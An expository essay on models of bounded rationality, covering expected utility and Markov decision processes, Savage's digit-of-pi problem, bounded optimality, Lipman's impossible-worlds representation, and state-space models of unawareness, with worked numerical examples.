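# Modelling bounded rationality in agents with limited computation: bounded optimality and state-space models

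## What a rational agent is, and what changes when thinking takes time

Bounded rationality is rational behaviour in an agent with limited time, memory or computing power. Economists, computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers study it because the standard theory of rational choice leaves out these limits. In that theory, an agent immediately sees everything that follows from what it knows, so it always finds its best option. No person or computer can do this except in very simple problems.

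Models of agents with limits fall broadly into two families, both of which modify ordinary decision theory. In state-space models, the states are either ways the world might be, as the agent sees it, or stages of the agent's own deliberation, and the agent is assumed to choose rationally among the options it sees in each state. In models based on bounded optimality, the problem is to find the program that a particular machine should run in a particular range of environments.

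### A single choice

Decision theory describes a choice with a few ingredients. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, defines the states as the relevant ways the world might be at a given time. The agent has a set of acts open to it. Each state $s$ has a probability $p(s)$, and the probabilities sum to 1. A utility function gives a number $u(s,a)$ for how good it is to take act $a$ in state $s$. The expected utility of an act is then the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

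$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a)$$

A rational agent, on this theory, takes an act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble that loses €10 or wins €20, each with probability one half. Suppose a coin toss decides the outcome and the agent values each euro equally. There are two states, heads and tails, and two acts, accept and decline. Accepting has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 and declining has 0, so the agent should accept. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility of accepting falls to ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer either act.

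John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for this rule in the 1940s. They put three conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. The agent must be able to rank all of them consistently. No gamble may be infinitely better than another. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not reverse their order. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as though it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem describes only the pattern of choices, not how the agent arrives at them.

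The agent also does not need to represent the probabilities and utilities itself. Icard points out that an engineer may stipulate a utility function for a device, and a biologist may measure an organism's utility by its number of offspring. An outsider then uses decision theory to evaluate the agent's behaviour, as in bounded optimality.

### Many choices in a row

Most agents choose repeatedly, and what they do now affects what they can do later. A policy, which Icard calls a "strategy", is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. Policies are usually studied in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a utility for taking each action in each state, and a probability $q(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the utility and the next state depend only on the present state and action.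 If earlier history matters, it can always be included in the state, though this greatly increases the number of states.

The value of an action in such a process has two parts: the utility it brings at once, and the value of the position in which it leaves the agent. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, states this for an agent that will go on to choose as well as possible:

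$$Q^*(s,a) = u(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utilities count for less. $Q^*$ appears on both sides of the equation because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it.

A farmer has a field that is either fertile or exhausted. Planting a fertile field yields 10 and exhausts it. Planting an exhausted field yields 2 and leaves it exhausted. Resting the field for a year yields nothing and leaves it fertile. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to plant the field when it is fertile and rest it when it is exhausted. The total discounted yield is then about 52.6 starting from a fertile field and 47.4 starting from an exhausted one. Planting the exhausted field would bring 2 now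 plus 0.9 × 47.4 later, or about 44.6, which is less than the 47.4 from resting it. A farmer who looked only at this year's yield would plant every year and, once the field was exhausted, collect 2 a year forever, for a discounted total of 20.

In this setting, a best policy takes an action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state it can reach. If it took an action with a lower $Q^*$ in one of those states, changing the policy in that state alone would improve it, so it could not have been a best policy. Conversely, an agent that picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state it reaches follows a best policy. Judging the agent by its individual actions is therefore equivalent to judging it by its whole policy.

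The argument depends on being able to change the action in one state without changing what the agent does in any other. This is always possible for a policy that is just a table of states and actions, but it may not be for a computer with a fixed memory, because the instructions that improve one response take up memory or time that other responses needed. The Markov decision process also leaves out the time that choosing takes, so the field stays as it is until the farmer has decided. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), note the same idealisation in the engineering theory of optimal control, which treats a controller as responding more or less instantly.

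### A bet on a remote digit of pi

The statistician Leonard Savage, himself one of the founders of modern decision theory, gave the standard example of what goes wrong. In a passage connected with his paper *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory the person would have to compute the digit, and Savage thought this "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize involved". (The journal misprinted the passage; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the wording of Savage's draft.)

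Suppose a person wins €10 for naming the digit correctly, with no penalty for a wrong answer, and computing the digit costs €15 in machine time. The digit is 7, but the person doesn't know this. A blind guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so the expected gain is €1. Computing the digit wins €10 but costs €15, a loss of €5, so guessing is the sensible choice.

Expected utility theory gives a different answer. The digits of pi are the same in every possible state of the world, so "the digit is 7" has probability 1. Naming 7 has an expected utility of 10, and naming anything else has an expected utility of 0. A person who says "4" has therefore chosen irrationally, even though a real person can reach the right answer only by luck or by calculation. The calculation also has no value under the theory, because an agent already certain of the digit learns nothing by working it out and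 would be foolish to spend even a cent on it.

The trouble comes from assuming that an agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved by accounting for the time and effort that thinking takes, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. He was inclined to think it would, but could not prove it.

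Icard, who traces a similar example to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, grants that the theory's verdicts have real force. If a chess player has a winning line, playing it would be best, however hard it is to find. But this defends the theory only as an account of which act would turn out best. The theory doesn't help a player with ten minutes left on the clock decide how much of that time to spend on this move, and it provides no way to compare different ways of spending it.

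### Simon's proposal

By then the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had been making the general complaint for more than a decade. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his surroundings clearly and widely, has stable preferences and can compute which course of action ranks highest. Simon wanted to replace this figure with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the access to information and "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms" in the environments where they live.

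He also suggested that some of what we call the environment may lie inside the organism's skin. A poor memory is then part of the agent's problem, and it constrains the solution just as a high price or a locked door does.

Simon's best-known model is satisficing, in which the agent searches until it finds an option that reaches a preset "aspiration level" and then stops. A house seller satisfices by taking the first offer above a fixed sum. Russell and Subramanian credit the idea with descriptive value but complain that it never became a general account of how to design an agent with limits. They say that one could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed.

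Icard notes that the phrase "bounded rationality" has had two meanings ever since. Much work in psychology and behavioural economics uses it for the ways people fall short of the classical standard. The other meaning, closer to what Simon called for, is a different standard that takes an agent's limits into account.

### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian sorted the candidates for such a standard into four:

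- Perfect rationality is the classical ideal. The agent acts at every instant so as to maximise its expected utility, given what it has perceived so far.
- Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return the choice that would have been rational when it began to deliberate.
- Metalevel rationality requires, for each decision, the best combination of a sequence of computations and the action that they lead to. Good called this "type II" rationality and defined it as maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation taken into account.
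- Bounded optimality requires the agent to run the program that does best, in expected utility, among all the programs its machine can run.

In chess, a perfectly rational player always makes the best move in time, which no machine can do. A calculatively rational program is easy to write, because it only has to search every line of play to the end. It would find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it would still be searching after it had lost on time. They therefore distinguish what is computable, meaning that some program eventually gives the answer, from the much smaller set of things that are feasible on a given machine, meaning that some program gives the answer when it is needed.

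Metalevel rationality takes into account the time spent thinking. A metalevel rational chess program would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move available within the time limit. But finding those positions is also a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move. Good's own rule for deciding which positions to examine was fairly simple and far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian argue that type II rationality cannot justify such a rule for a single decision, because some other sequence of computations would have done better. The rule makes sense only as part of a program that has to handle many positions. They allow that Good and Simon may have had something like this in mind, though both wrote as if the question were how to deliberate about each decision.

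Bounded optimality is attainable by definition. A computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must do at least as well as all the rest. But the definition gives no method for finding that program. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge this for chess on a personal computer of their day.

### Three things called a state

The word "state" has three meanings in this literature, and a game of chess against the clock contains all of them.

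In decision theory, a state is a way the world might be. In a chess game, it includes the position of the pieces, the time left and the opponent's habits. The state determines what an act would lead to. Economists have extended the notion to cover facts that the agent could work out but has not. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) models an agent who has not computed the value of a complicated function as treating that value as dependent on the state of the world, even though the value is mathematically fixed.

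A state can also be a stage of deliberation, a record of which calculations the agent has carried out and their results. Our chess player has looked four moves deep into the queen sacrifice and has not yet considered the quiet rook move. Lipman's model contains such records too, called histories. After each history, the agent either acts or computes something further. The agent uses this kind of state to decide whether to keep thinking, and about what.

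Computer scientists mostly use "state" to mean a configuration of a machine, the contents of its memory at a given moment. In Russell and Subramanian's formal account, the machine takes a program, an internal state and a new perception, runs for one time step, and produces an action and a new internal state. Often the action is to do nothing, because the program has not finished. This kind of state is used to work out what the machine will do next. It is usually much more detailed than a stage of deliberation, since two computers can examine the same moves and store them quite differently.

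Russell and Subramanian strictly separate an agent's internal states from the states of its environment, and they define utility over the environment's history alone. In their account, thinking therefore lowers utility only because the environment changes in the meantime. For example, the clock may run down, or the next letter may arrive at the sorting machine before the last one has gone into its bin.

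A "state-space model" of bounded rationality represents an agent's knowledge or deliberation by a list of states. Machine-learning engineers use the same name for an unrelated type of neural network that reads a sequence piece by piece and keeps a running numerical summary.

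## A box whose contents must be calculated: uncomputed facts as possible states

Savage's digit of pi is a fact that an agent could work out but has not. Decision theory can treat such a fact like tomorrow's weather, with a separate state for each value the digit might have. The difficulty is that all but one of these states contradict the rules of arithmetic.

### The same act as a sure $200

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, begins with a choice between $100 and a box. The agent learns that the box holds $f(1)$ dollars and sees the definition of $f$ on a blackboard:

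$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the 10,000th digit of } \sqrt{2} \text{ is } x \\ 200 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The box is therefore empty if the 10,000th digit is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. Lipman stipulates that it holds $200. The agent has everything it needs to find this out, including mathematics textbooks, but hasn't done the calculation.

In the standard theory, a state is a complete and consistent description of a way the world might be. The 10,000th digit of √2 therefore has the same value in every state, as Savage's digit of pi did, and the agent counts as knowing it.

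Taking the money pays \$100 in every state. Taking the box pays \$0 in states where $f(1) = 0$ and \$200 in all others. But no consistent state has $f(1) = 0$, so the box pays \$200 in every state. It is therefore the same act as taking a sure \$200, and the agent should prefer it to \$100 or even \$199.

Suppose the agent needs $100 for the train home and has no use for more. If it hasn't calculated the digit, it would sensibly take the $100, because the box might be empty. The theory could describe this risk with ten states if a ten-sided die had decided whether to fill the box, but it has no way to represent the risk when the contents depend on the digit of √2.

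The assumption responsible is logical omniscience. Jago (2006) lists seven versions of it in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*. The strongest is that an agent who knows something also knows everything it entails. Weaker versions require only that the agent know all truths of logic, or that an agent who knows "A and B" also know A. A realistic model must give up the strongest version but might keep some of the others, since a person who knows that it is cold and wet presumably knows that it is wet.

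The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the modern logic of knowledge in 1962, at first defended the assumption as an ideal. He argued that an agent can't reasonably keep denying that it knows something once it has been shown, by an argument it accepts, that this follows from what it knows. Jago replies that some proofs are too long for any physical being to follow. If the defence requires only that a proof exist, it is circular, because it only repeats that the conclusion follows from the premises. The defence also doesn't help someone who must choose between the money and the box before seeing the proof.

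### Worlds where the arithmetic goes wrong

Hintikka later changed his mind. He had analysed knowledge in terms of the worlds that an agent cannot rule out. If I don't know whether it is raining, it is raining in some of these worlds and dry in others, and looking out of the window rules out one group or the other. Hintikka (1975), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, set out four claims that cannot all be true:

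1. An agent knows something exactly when it is true in every world the agent cannot rule out.
2. People sometimes fail to know a logical consequence of what they know.
3. A sentence is a truth of logic exactly when it is true in every possible world.
4. Every world that an agent cannot rule out is logically possible.

He gave up the fourth. He argued that people who haven't followed every consequence of their knowledge must "keep a logical eye on options which only look possible". He called these options "impossible possible worlds", and they are now usually called impossible worlds.

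Ian Hacking had already applied a similar idea to probabilities in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), starting from Savage's example of a digit of pi. He proposed that an agent has to assign probability 1 only to logical truths that it knows to be true. Until the agent has calculated a digit, it may treat all ten values as possible.

Applied to the box, this gives ten worlds, one for each value of the 10,000th digit. An agent with no reason to favour any digit gives each world a probability of one tenth. The box is empty in one of them and holds $200 in the other nine, so its expected payment is

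$$\tfrac{1}{10} \times 0 + \tfrac{9}{10} \times 200 = 180.$$

An agent that values each dollar equally should now choose the box over $100 but would prefer a sure $190 to the box. The traveller who needs exactly $100 for the train should take the $100. If getting home has a utility of 1 and being stranded has a utility of 0, the $100 has an expected utility of 1 and the box has an expected utility of 0.9.

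Calculating the digit can now also have value, because the answer may change the agent's choice. The ten worlds do not determine how the agent should revise its probabilities as it calculates. Later theories, such as logical induction, address that question.

### Three objections to a longer list of states

Lipman has three objections to keeping Savage's theory and simply allowing inconsistent states, even if ten worlds are enough for the box.

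First, a longer list of states makes the agent's task harder. In Savage's theory, an act assigns a consequence to every state, and the agent must be able to rank all such acts. √2 has only one possible decimal expansion, so on the consistent list, a bet on its digits amounts to a single sum of money. Lipman imagines an agent who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and thinks that each could be any number. He says this requires "at least 100,000" states, so an act becomes a list of at least 100,000 sums. It seems odd to model a limited agent by requiring it to rank so many more acts.

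The figure of 100,000 is the number of statements such as "the 57th digit is 3", with ten possible digits at each of 10,000 positions. But a state has to settle every digit at once, so an agent that considers every combination possible needs $10^{10,000}$ states. An agent that believes the digits are connected needs fewer. At the extreme, ten states would be enough to leave each digit open, one with all zeros, one with all ones, and so on up to nines. However, an agent with only those ten states would think that learning one digit revealed all the rest.

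The second objection is that nothing determines which absurd states belong on the list. Lipman changes the function to $f(x) = 200x$ and supposes that the agent understands multiplication but doesn't realise that $f(1) = 200$. The model then needs a state in which 200 times 1 is something other than 200. A state in which it rains on a day that turns out to be dry can be described in full without contradiction, but no consistent description includes both ordinary multiplication and a different value for 200 times 1.

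Hintikka partly answered this question. He treated a sentence as a game in which two players draw objects from an urn, with one draw for each nested "every" or "some". "Everyone admires someone" takes two draws. One player picks a person, and the other tries to pick someone whom that person admires. The urn's contents stay the same throughout the game in an ordinary world, but in Hintikka's impossible worlds they change too late to affect the games for simple sentences, which take few draws.

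Suppose an urn offers two objects, a and b, on the first two draws but only a on the third. The sentence "for every x and every y, there is a z identical to x" is a truth of logic because x can normally be picked again as z. In this urn it is false, because if x is b, nobody can pick it on the third draw. An agent that considers only two draws will not notice the fault. The impossible worlds it accepts as possible are therefore those whose faults appear only after more draws than it considers.

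But the urn affects only "every" and "some". The game's rules for "and", "or" and "not" are the usual ones, so the agent still knows every truth of logic built from simple statements using only these three words, even one a million words long. Jago concludes that this response to logical omniscience fails, as Hintikka's earlier one did.

Lipman considers his third objection perhaps the most important. Savage's theory relies on the preferences an agent would have after learning that the true state lies in some group of states, and it requires these preferences to be well behaved. Suppose the agent learns that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a. Together, these facts imply that a holds $30 more than itself. If the list of states includes inconsistent ones like this, the theory requires the agent to have a well-behaved preference among the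 envelopes after such news, but it is hard to see what a sensible preference would be.

### Deriving the worlds from the agent's choices

Lipman leaves impossible worlds out of the problem the agent faces. He starts with ordinary acts and consistent information, observes how the agent ranks the acts after receiving different pieces of information, and constructs whatever worlds would account for the rankings.

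The pieces of information, which may be English sentences or mathematical formulas, form a set $\Phi$. Each consistent collection $I$ of these pieces is an information set that the agent might receive. A possible world is a consistent collection to which one can add no other piece without contradiction. $S$ is the set of possible worlds, and $S(I)$ contains those in which everything in $I$ is true. An act assigns a sum of money to each possible world, as before.

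For each information set $I$, the agent has a ranking of acts $\succsim_I$, which it holds after receiving $I$ and thinking about it in whatever way it does. Lipman takes all these rankings as given, whereas the usual theory starts with one ranking, held before any information arrives, and derives the later ones by updating probabilities.

Two information sets are logically equivalent if they are true in the same possible worlds. Under ordinary expected utility, they must lead to the same ranking, because updating on either one leaves the same worlds. This excludes framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same facts in different words. Lipman therefore records which equivalences the agent recognises:

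$$I \approx I' \iff S(I) = S(I') \text{ and } \succsim_I \,=\, \succsim_{I'}$$

If $I$ and $I'$ are logically equivalent but the agent responds to them differently, the modeller adds a world in which one is true and the other is not. The extended set of worlds, $S^*$, contains all of $S$, and two information sets must be true in the same worlds of $S^*$ exactly when the agent responds to them in the same way. In symbols, $S^*(I) = S^*(I')$ if and only if $I \approx I'$.

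Such a set does not always exist. To find out when it does, Lipman defines a relation "at least as informative as". An information set $I$ is at least as informative as $I'$ if the agent recognises the two as equivalent, or recognises $I$ as equivalent to $I$ and $I'$ together. In the second case, someone who has heard $I$ gains nothing by hearing $I'$. He then imposes two main conditions:

- *Representability.* After each information set, some utility function gives the agent's ranking of the acts. The only exceptions are "null" information sets, after which the agent is indifferent between all acts.
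- *Consistency.* The relation "at least as informative as" is transitive, so if $I$ is at least as informative as $I'$, and $I'$ as $I''$, then $I$ is at least as informative as $I''$. Also, $I$ is at least as informative as $I'$ exactly when it is at least as informative as each single statement in $I'$.

He assumes finitely many possible worlds and finitely many different rankings. He also needs one of two conditions. The first is that $\Phi$ contains at least one contradiction. The second is that if an agent recognises that its information identifies the true world, it judges acts only by their utility in that world, and that the utility scale has no gaps and no maximum or minimum.

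An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it maximised expected utility over $S^*$. More exactly, there is a utility function $u$, a probability distribution $\mu$ over $S^*$, and a rule $h$ that extends every act to the impossible worlds, such that for every non-null $I$

$$f \succsim_I g \iff E_\mu[u(h(f)(s^*)) \mid S^*(I)] \;\geq\; E_\mu[u(h(g)(s^*)) \mid S^*(I)].$$

In the possible worlds, $h(f)$ yields the same outcome as $f$. The possible worlds in $S(I)$ must also have positive total probability, since otherwise one could put all the probability on impossible worlds and represent almost any behaviour. Conversely, every agent with such a representation satisfies representability and consistency.

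A very small version of the box problem has one piece of information, V, which states that the box holds $200. V follows from the blackboard, so the only possible world is the one in which V is true. With only one possible world, an act is a sum of money, and the box is the act 200. The agent prefers $190 to the box before it is told V, but prefers the box afterwards. Learning V changes the ranking even though V was already implied, so $S^*$ must include a second world in which V is not true. Suppose this world has a probability of 0.1, and that the box pays nothing there while every other sum pays its normal amount. The box is then worth $180 before the agent learns V and $200 after.

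This meets all three objections. The agent ranks only the original acts. A world enters the model only if the agent's responses require it. Since the agent never receives inconsistent information, nobody has to ask what it would do about the three envelopes.

But the small model fails if someone also offers the agent a sure $200. The box and the $200 are still the same function on $S$, so the agent cannot prefer one to the other, although the difference between them was the reason for abandoning logical omniscience. In his conclusion, Lipman suggests solving this by defining acts on pieces of information instead of on possible worlds, but he leaves that version for later work.

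### A traveller who does not put two facts together

In one of Lipman's examples, an agent recognises every implication from one statement to another but may miss what follows from two statements together. Lipman shows that each impossible world can then be built by choosing one or more groups of possible worlds, collecting for each group the statements true in all its worlds, and pooling these collections.

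Imagine a traveller who wants to know when a train leaves. There are five possible pieces of information:

- A: it leaves after noon.
- B: it leaves before one.
- C: it leaves between noon and one.
- M: it leaves at noon or earlier.
- L: it leaves at one or later.

These give three possible worlds. The lunchtime and afternoon worlds share only A, and the morning and lunchtime worlds share only B. Combining what each pair shares gives an impossible world where A and B are true and C is false. The traveller can also buy a bet that pays $10 if the train leaves between noon and one.

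| World | True statements | The bet pays |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | B, M | $0 |
| Lunchtime | A, B, C | $10 |
| Afternoon | A, L | $0 |
| Impossible | A, B | $0 |

The traveller values the bet at $10 after hearing C, but at only $7 after hearing A and B, which together amount to C. Ordinary expected utility does not allow this difference, because only the lunchtime world remains in both cases. In the extended model, A and B leave both the lunchtime world and the impossible one. If their probabilities are in the ratio 7 to 3, the bet is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = $7. Hearing C removes the impossible world and raises the value to $10.

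Lipman's rule also excludes some absurdities. No world can have C true and A false, because C is true in only one possible world, the lunchtime world, and A is true there too. This fits a traveller who always sees that "between noon and one" implies "after noon".

The traveller's choices still do not fully determine the impossible world. M might also be true there, in which case the train leaves after noon, before one, and at noon or earlier. If every act has the same payoff in the impossible world as in the morning world, the traveller ranks the acts the same way whether or not M is true there. Lipman acknowledges that the extended set of worlds is generally not unique.

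### Representing choices and explaining them

Models of bounded rationality often assume that an agent makes the best use of its limited abilities. A common complaint is that finding the best use is harder than the problem the agent couldn't solve, and that it leads to the regress Lipman studied in 1991. Lipman believes his theorem avoids this complaint. He argues that it makes no sense to ask how the agent manages to calculate with impossible worlds, because the calculation is "simply our representation of whatever it is the agent in fact manages to do".

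This answers that complaint. Lipman's theorem doesn't require anyone to imagine a false value for a digit of √2, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's doesn't require anyone to calculate expected utilities. The modeller must do the hard calculation, however, to know which pieces of information are consistent. For the box, this means finding the 10,000th digit before setting up the model.

The same reply limits what the impossible worlds can explain. In the small version of the box problem, the agent prefers $190 to the box until it hears V. At least three different accounts of the second world fit this behaviour:

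| Probability of the impossible world | The box pays there | A sure sum of $x pays there | Expected payment of the box | Expected payment of $190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0 | $x | $180 | $190 |
| 0.5 | $160 | $x | $180 | $190 |
| 0.5 | −$20 | $0 | $90 | $95 |

The first row is the natural interpretation, in which the agent thinks there is a one in ten chance that the box is empty. The last row follows the method in Lipman's proof, which gives the worlds equal probability and then adjusts the payments to produce the right rankings. Here even a "sure" $190 pays nothing in the impossible world. The theorem allows this because it places no restriction on $h$ outside the possible worlds. Lipman leaves the task of finding reasonable restrictions for later work.

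He also says informally that an agent who turns down the box must believe it possible that $f(1) = 0$. The formal result requires only a world in which "the box holds $200" is not true. Whether "the box is empty" is true in that world does not affect any ranking, because that statement contradicts the blackboard and so never appears in the agent's information.

An observer who finds that an agent needs extra worlds cannot conclude from this alone that it has missed an implication. Savage's sure-thing principle requires that a choice between two acts not depend on states in which they pay the same. People who prefer known odds to unknown ones can violate it without making a logical mistake. Lipman shows that his method can represent such people too, by adding worlds in which the only true statements are those true in all of several possible worlds. In one of these added worlds, "the ball is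 red or black" might be true although neither "the ball is red" nor "the ball is black" is.

The model does make some predictions. Suppose that once the traveller knows the train leaves between noon and one, they gain nothing from hearing that it leaves after noon, and that once they know it leaves after noon, they gain nothing from hearing that it leaves after eleven. By transitivity, someone who knows the train leaves between noon and one should gain nothing from hearing that it leaves after eleven. An experimenter could test this with bets.

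Lipman also describes how the model might apply to contracts. If one party dislikes risk and the other doesn't mind it, standard theory predicts a contract that gives the first party the same income in every state. A complicated contract might do this in every possible world and still look risky to someone who hasn't worked out its implications, so that person might prefer a simpler one.

Predicting a new choice is harder. In ordinary expected utility, the agent's original probabilities and utilities are enough to predict its response to any later information. Lipman's model takes the responses themselves as data, and he doubts that anyone could observe enough of them for a conclusive test. If an agent turned down a box that depended on √2, we can't infer from this whether it would turn down one that depended on √3, or whether it would change its mind given another hour.

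Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, also start from behaviour, but they focus on identifying which implications an agent fails to perceive. They argue that such failures account for a wide range of choices observed in experiments. A list of missed implications would explain the traveller's $7 bet better than an impossible world whose contents are partly arbitrary. But predicting which implications someone will miss in a new problem also requires knowing something about how they reason.

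Lipman's consistency condition makes it hard to add a limit on reasoning time. An agent with time to calculate 1,000 more digits of √2 can get from the first 8,000 digits to the 9,000th, and from the first 9,000 to the 10,000th, but not from the first 8,000 to the 10,000th. If one piece of information counts as "at least as informative as" another when the agent can deduce the second from the first, the relation is therefore not transitive. Lipman acknowledges that his condition thus excludes reasoning with a fixed amount of time or other resources, which is the most familiar kind of bounded rationality.

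He suggests another way to account for the effort of computation, through the acts available to the agent. An agent choosing between $100 and a $200 box may not bother to calculate the digit, but it probably would if the box held a million dollars. It would then recognise equivalences it had missed, and its set of worlds would change. One could in principle infer how much effort the calculation takes the agent by observing how its worlds vary with the stakes.

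## An agent who has never thought of a possibility: the limits of standard state spaces

The agent facing Lipman's box knows what it has failed to work out, the 10,000th digit of √2. Other agents have not even thought of the question. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, borrow an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it. Such a rule had never occurred to Hart, which is different from thinking it unlikely, so he could not have written a clause about it into his contract with the builder.

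Economists call this unawareness and distinguish it from ordinary ignorance. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS because she did not foresee that such a disease could exist. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have been ignorant instead, because she would have known that she didn't know.

### Watson and the quiet night

The standard model of knowledge has a set of states $\Omega$. An event is a set of states, so "there is an intruder" is the set of all states with an intruder. For each state $\omega$, the set $P(\omega)$ contains the states that the agent considers possible when $\omega$ is the true one. The agent knows an event if it holds in all of them:

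$$K(E) = \{\omega : P(\omega) \subseteq E\}$$

$K(E)$ is itself an event, the set of states in which the agent knows $E$. The symbol $\neg$ means "the states outside", so $\neg K(E)$ is the event that the agent doesn't know $E$, and $K(\neg K(E))$ is the event that it knows that it doesn't know $E$.

Economists usually assume that $P$ sorts the states into groups that don't overlap, and that the agent knows only which group the true state is in. Whenever such an agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't know it. That isn't true of Hart. Around 1990, several economists tried to represent unawareness like Hart's by letting the groups overlap.

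Dekel and colleagues adapt an example of this kind from John Geanakoplos. A house has a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at intruding dogs. In state a the intruder is a human, in state b it is a dog, and in state c there is no intruder. Watson learns from a bark that the state is a, and from a howl that it is b. If neither animal made a sound, Sherlock Holmes would conclude that there was no intruder, but Watson draws no conclusion from the silence and still considers all three states possible. The sets of states Watson considers possible are therefore $P(a) = \{a\}$, $P(b) = \{b\}$ and $P(c) = \{a,b,c\}$.

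Watson knows that there is a human intruder only in state a. In state b he has heard the howl, so he knows that he doesn't know there is an intruder. In state c he doesn't know there is one, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he hasn't ruled out state a, where he would know. He therefore seems, in state c, to be unaware of a human intruder.

The problem appears when we apply the same test to Watson's unawareness itself. Watson is unaware of the human intruder only in state c, so his unawareness is the event $\{c\}$. He never knows $\{c\}$, since no signal leads him to it. "Watson doesn't know $\{c\}$" is therefore true in every state, so he always knows that he doesn't know $\{c\}$. By the test, this makes him aware of $\{c\}$. In state c, then, he has not thought of a human intruder, yet he is aware of the possibility that he has not thought of one.

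### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues show that this is a general problem. They let $U(E)$ be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of $E$. They don't define $U$ by a formula, but require it to meet three conditions for every event $E$:

- *Plausibility:* $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$. An agent unaware of an event doesn't know it, and doesn't know that it doesn't know it.
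- *KU introspection:* $K(U(E)) = \emptyset$. An agent never knows of a specific event that it is unaware of it.
- *AU introspection:* $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$. An agent unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Two other conditions on knowledge are standard. Necessitation, $K(\Omega) = \Omega$, means that the agent always knows the event that is true in every state. Monotonicity means that if $E \subseteq F$, then $K(E) \subseteq K(F)$, so an agent that knows an event knows whatever follows from it. Any $K$ derived from a $P$ satisfies both, but the theorem needs only one.

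The proof takes three steps:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$ | AU introspection |
| $U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E)))$ | Plausibility, applied to the event $U(E)$ |
| $\neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega)$ | By KU introspection $K(U(E))$ is empty, so $\neg K(U(E))$ is all of $\Omega$ |

An agent who is unaware of even one event therefore does not know $\Omega$. Under necessitation, the agent knows $\Omega$ in every state, so $U(E)$ is empty for every event $E$ and the agent is never unaware of anything. If we assume monotonicity instead, an agent who does not know $\Omega$ cannot know any other event, because every event implies $\Omega$. An agent who is unaware of even one event then knows nothing.

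A modeller could give up both conditions on knowledge. Dekel and colleagues construct a three-state example without them, in which the agent is unaware of some events and knows others. But in state c this agent knows "a or c" and doesn't know "a, b or c", although it is aware of both. To exclude such cases they propose weak necessitation, $\neg U(F) \subseteq K(\Omega)$, which requires an agent aware of an event to know at least the obvious tautologies about it, such as "if F, then F". In a standard model every tautology is the event $\Omega$, so under this condition an agent that doesn't know $\Omega$ is unaware of every $F$. Together with the three steps above, this implies that an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

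They trace the result to the standard model's use of states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. Driveway regulations appear in the analyst's description of Hart's house but not in Hart's own.

### A separate space for each vocabulary

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) separate the two descriptions by using a lattice of state spaces, ordered by how much their states can describe.

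In their example, a buyer is considering a firm worth 100. An innovation would raise its value by 10 and a lawsuit would lower it by 10. The richest space has four states, each specifying whether the innovation and the lawsuit occur. Two spaces below it have two states each, one covering only the innovation and the other only the lawsuit. The lowest space has a single state that covers neither. A projection maps each state to its counterpart in a poorer space by leaving out what the poorer vocabulary cannot express.

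The event "there is an innovation" contains every state, in any space, that specifies that there is one. Its negation contains every state that specifies that there is none. States in the lawsuit space do not specify whether there is an innovation, so they belong to neither event. If the owner considers only states in that space possible, he is unaware of the innovation.

The lattice changes the last step of the proof. Each space has its own empty event, a contradiction phrased in that space's vocabulary. When $K(U(E))$ is the empty event in the vocabulary of $E$, its negation contains only the states where $E$ can be expressed, not every state in the lattice. In this model, an agent knows this negation exactly when it is aware of $E$, so the last step shows only that an agent unaware of $E$ is unaware of $E$.

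Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, points out that this gives up KU introspection as Dekel and colleagues wrote it, with a single empty event. It also gives up part of the ordinary algebra of events, since "E" need not entail "E or F" in the lattice when describing F requires words that the description of E lacks.

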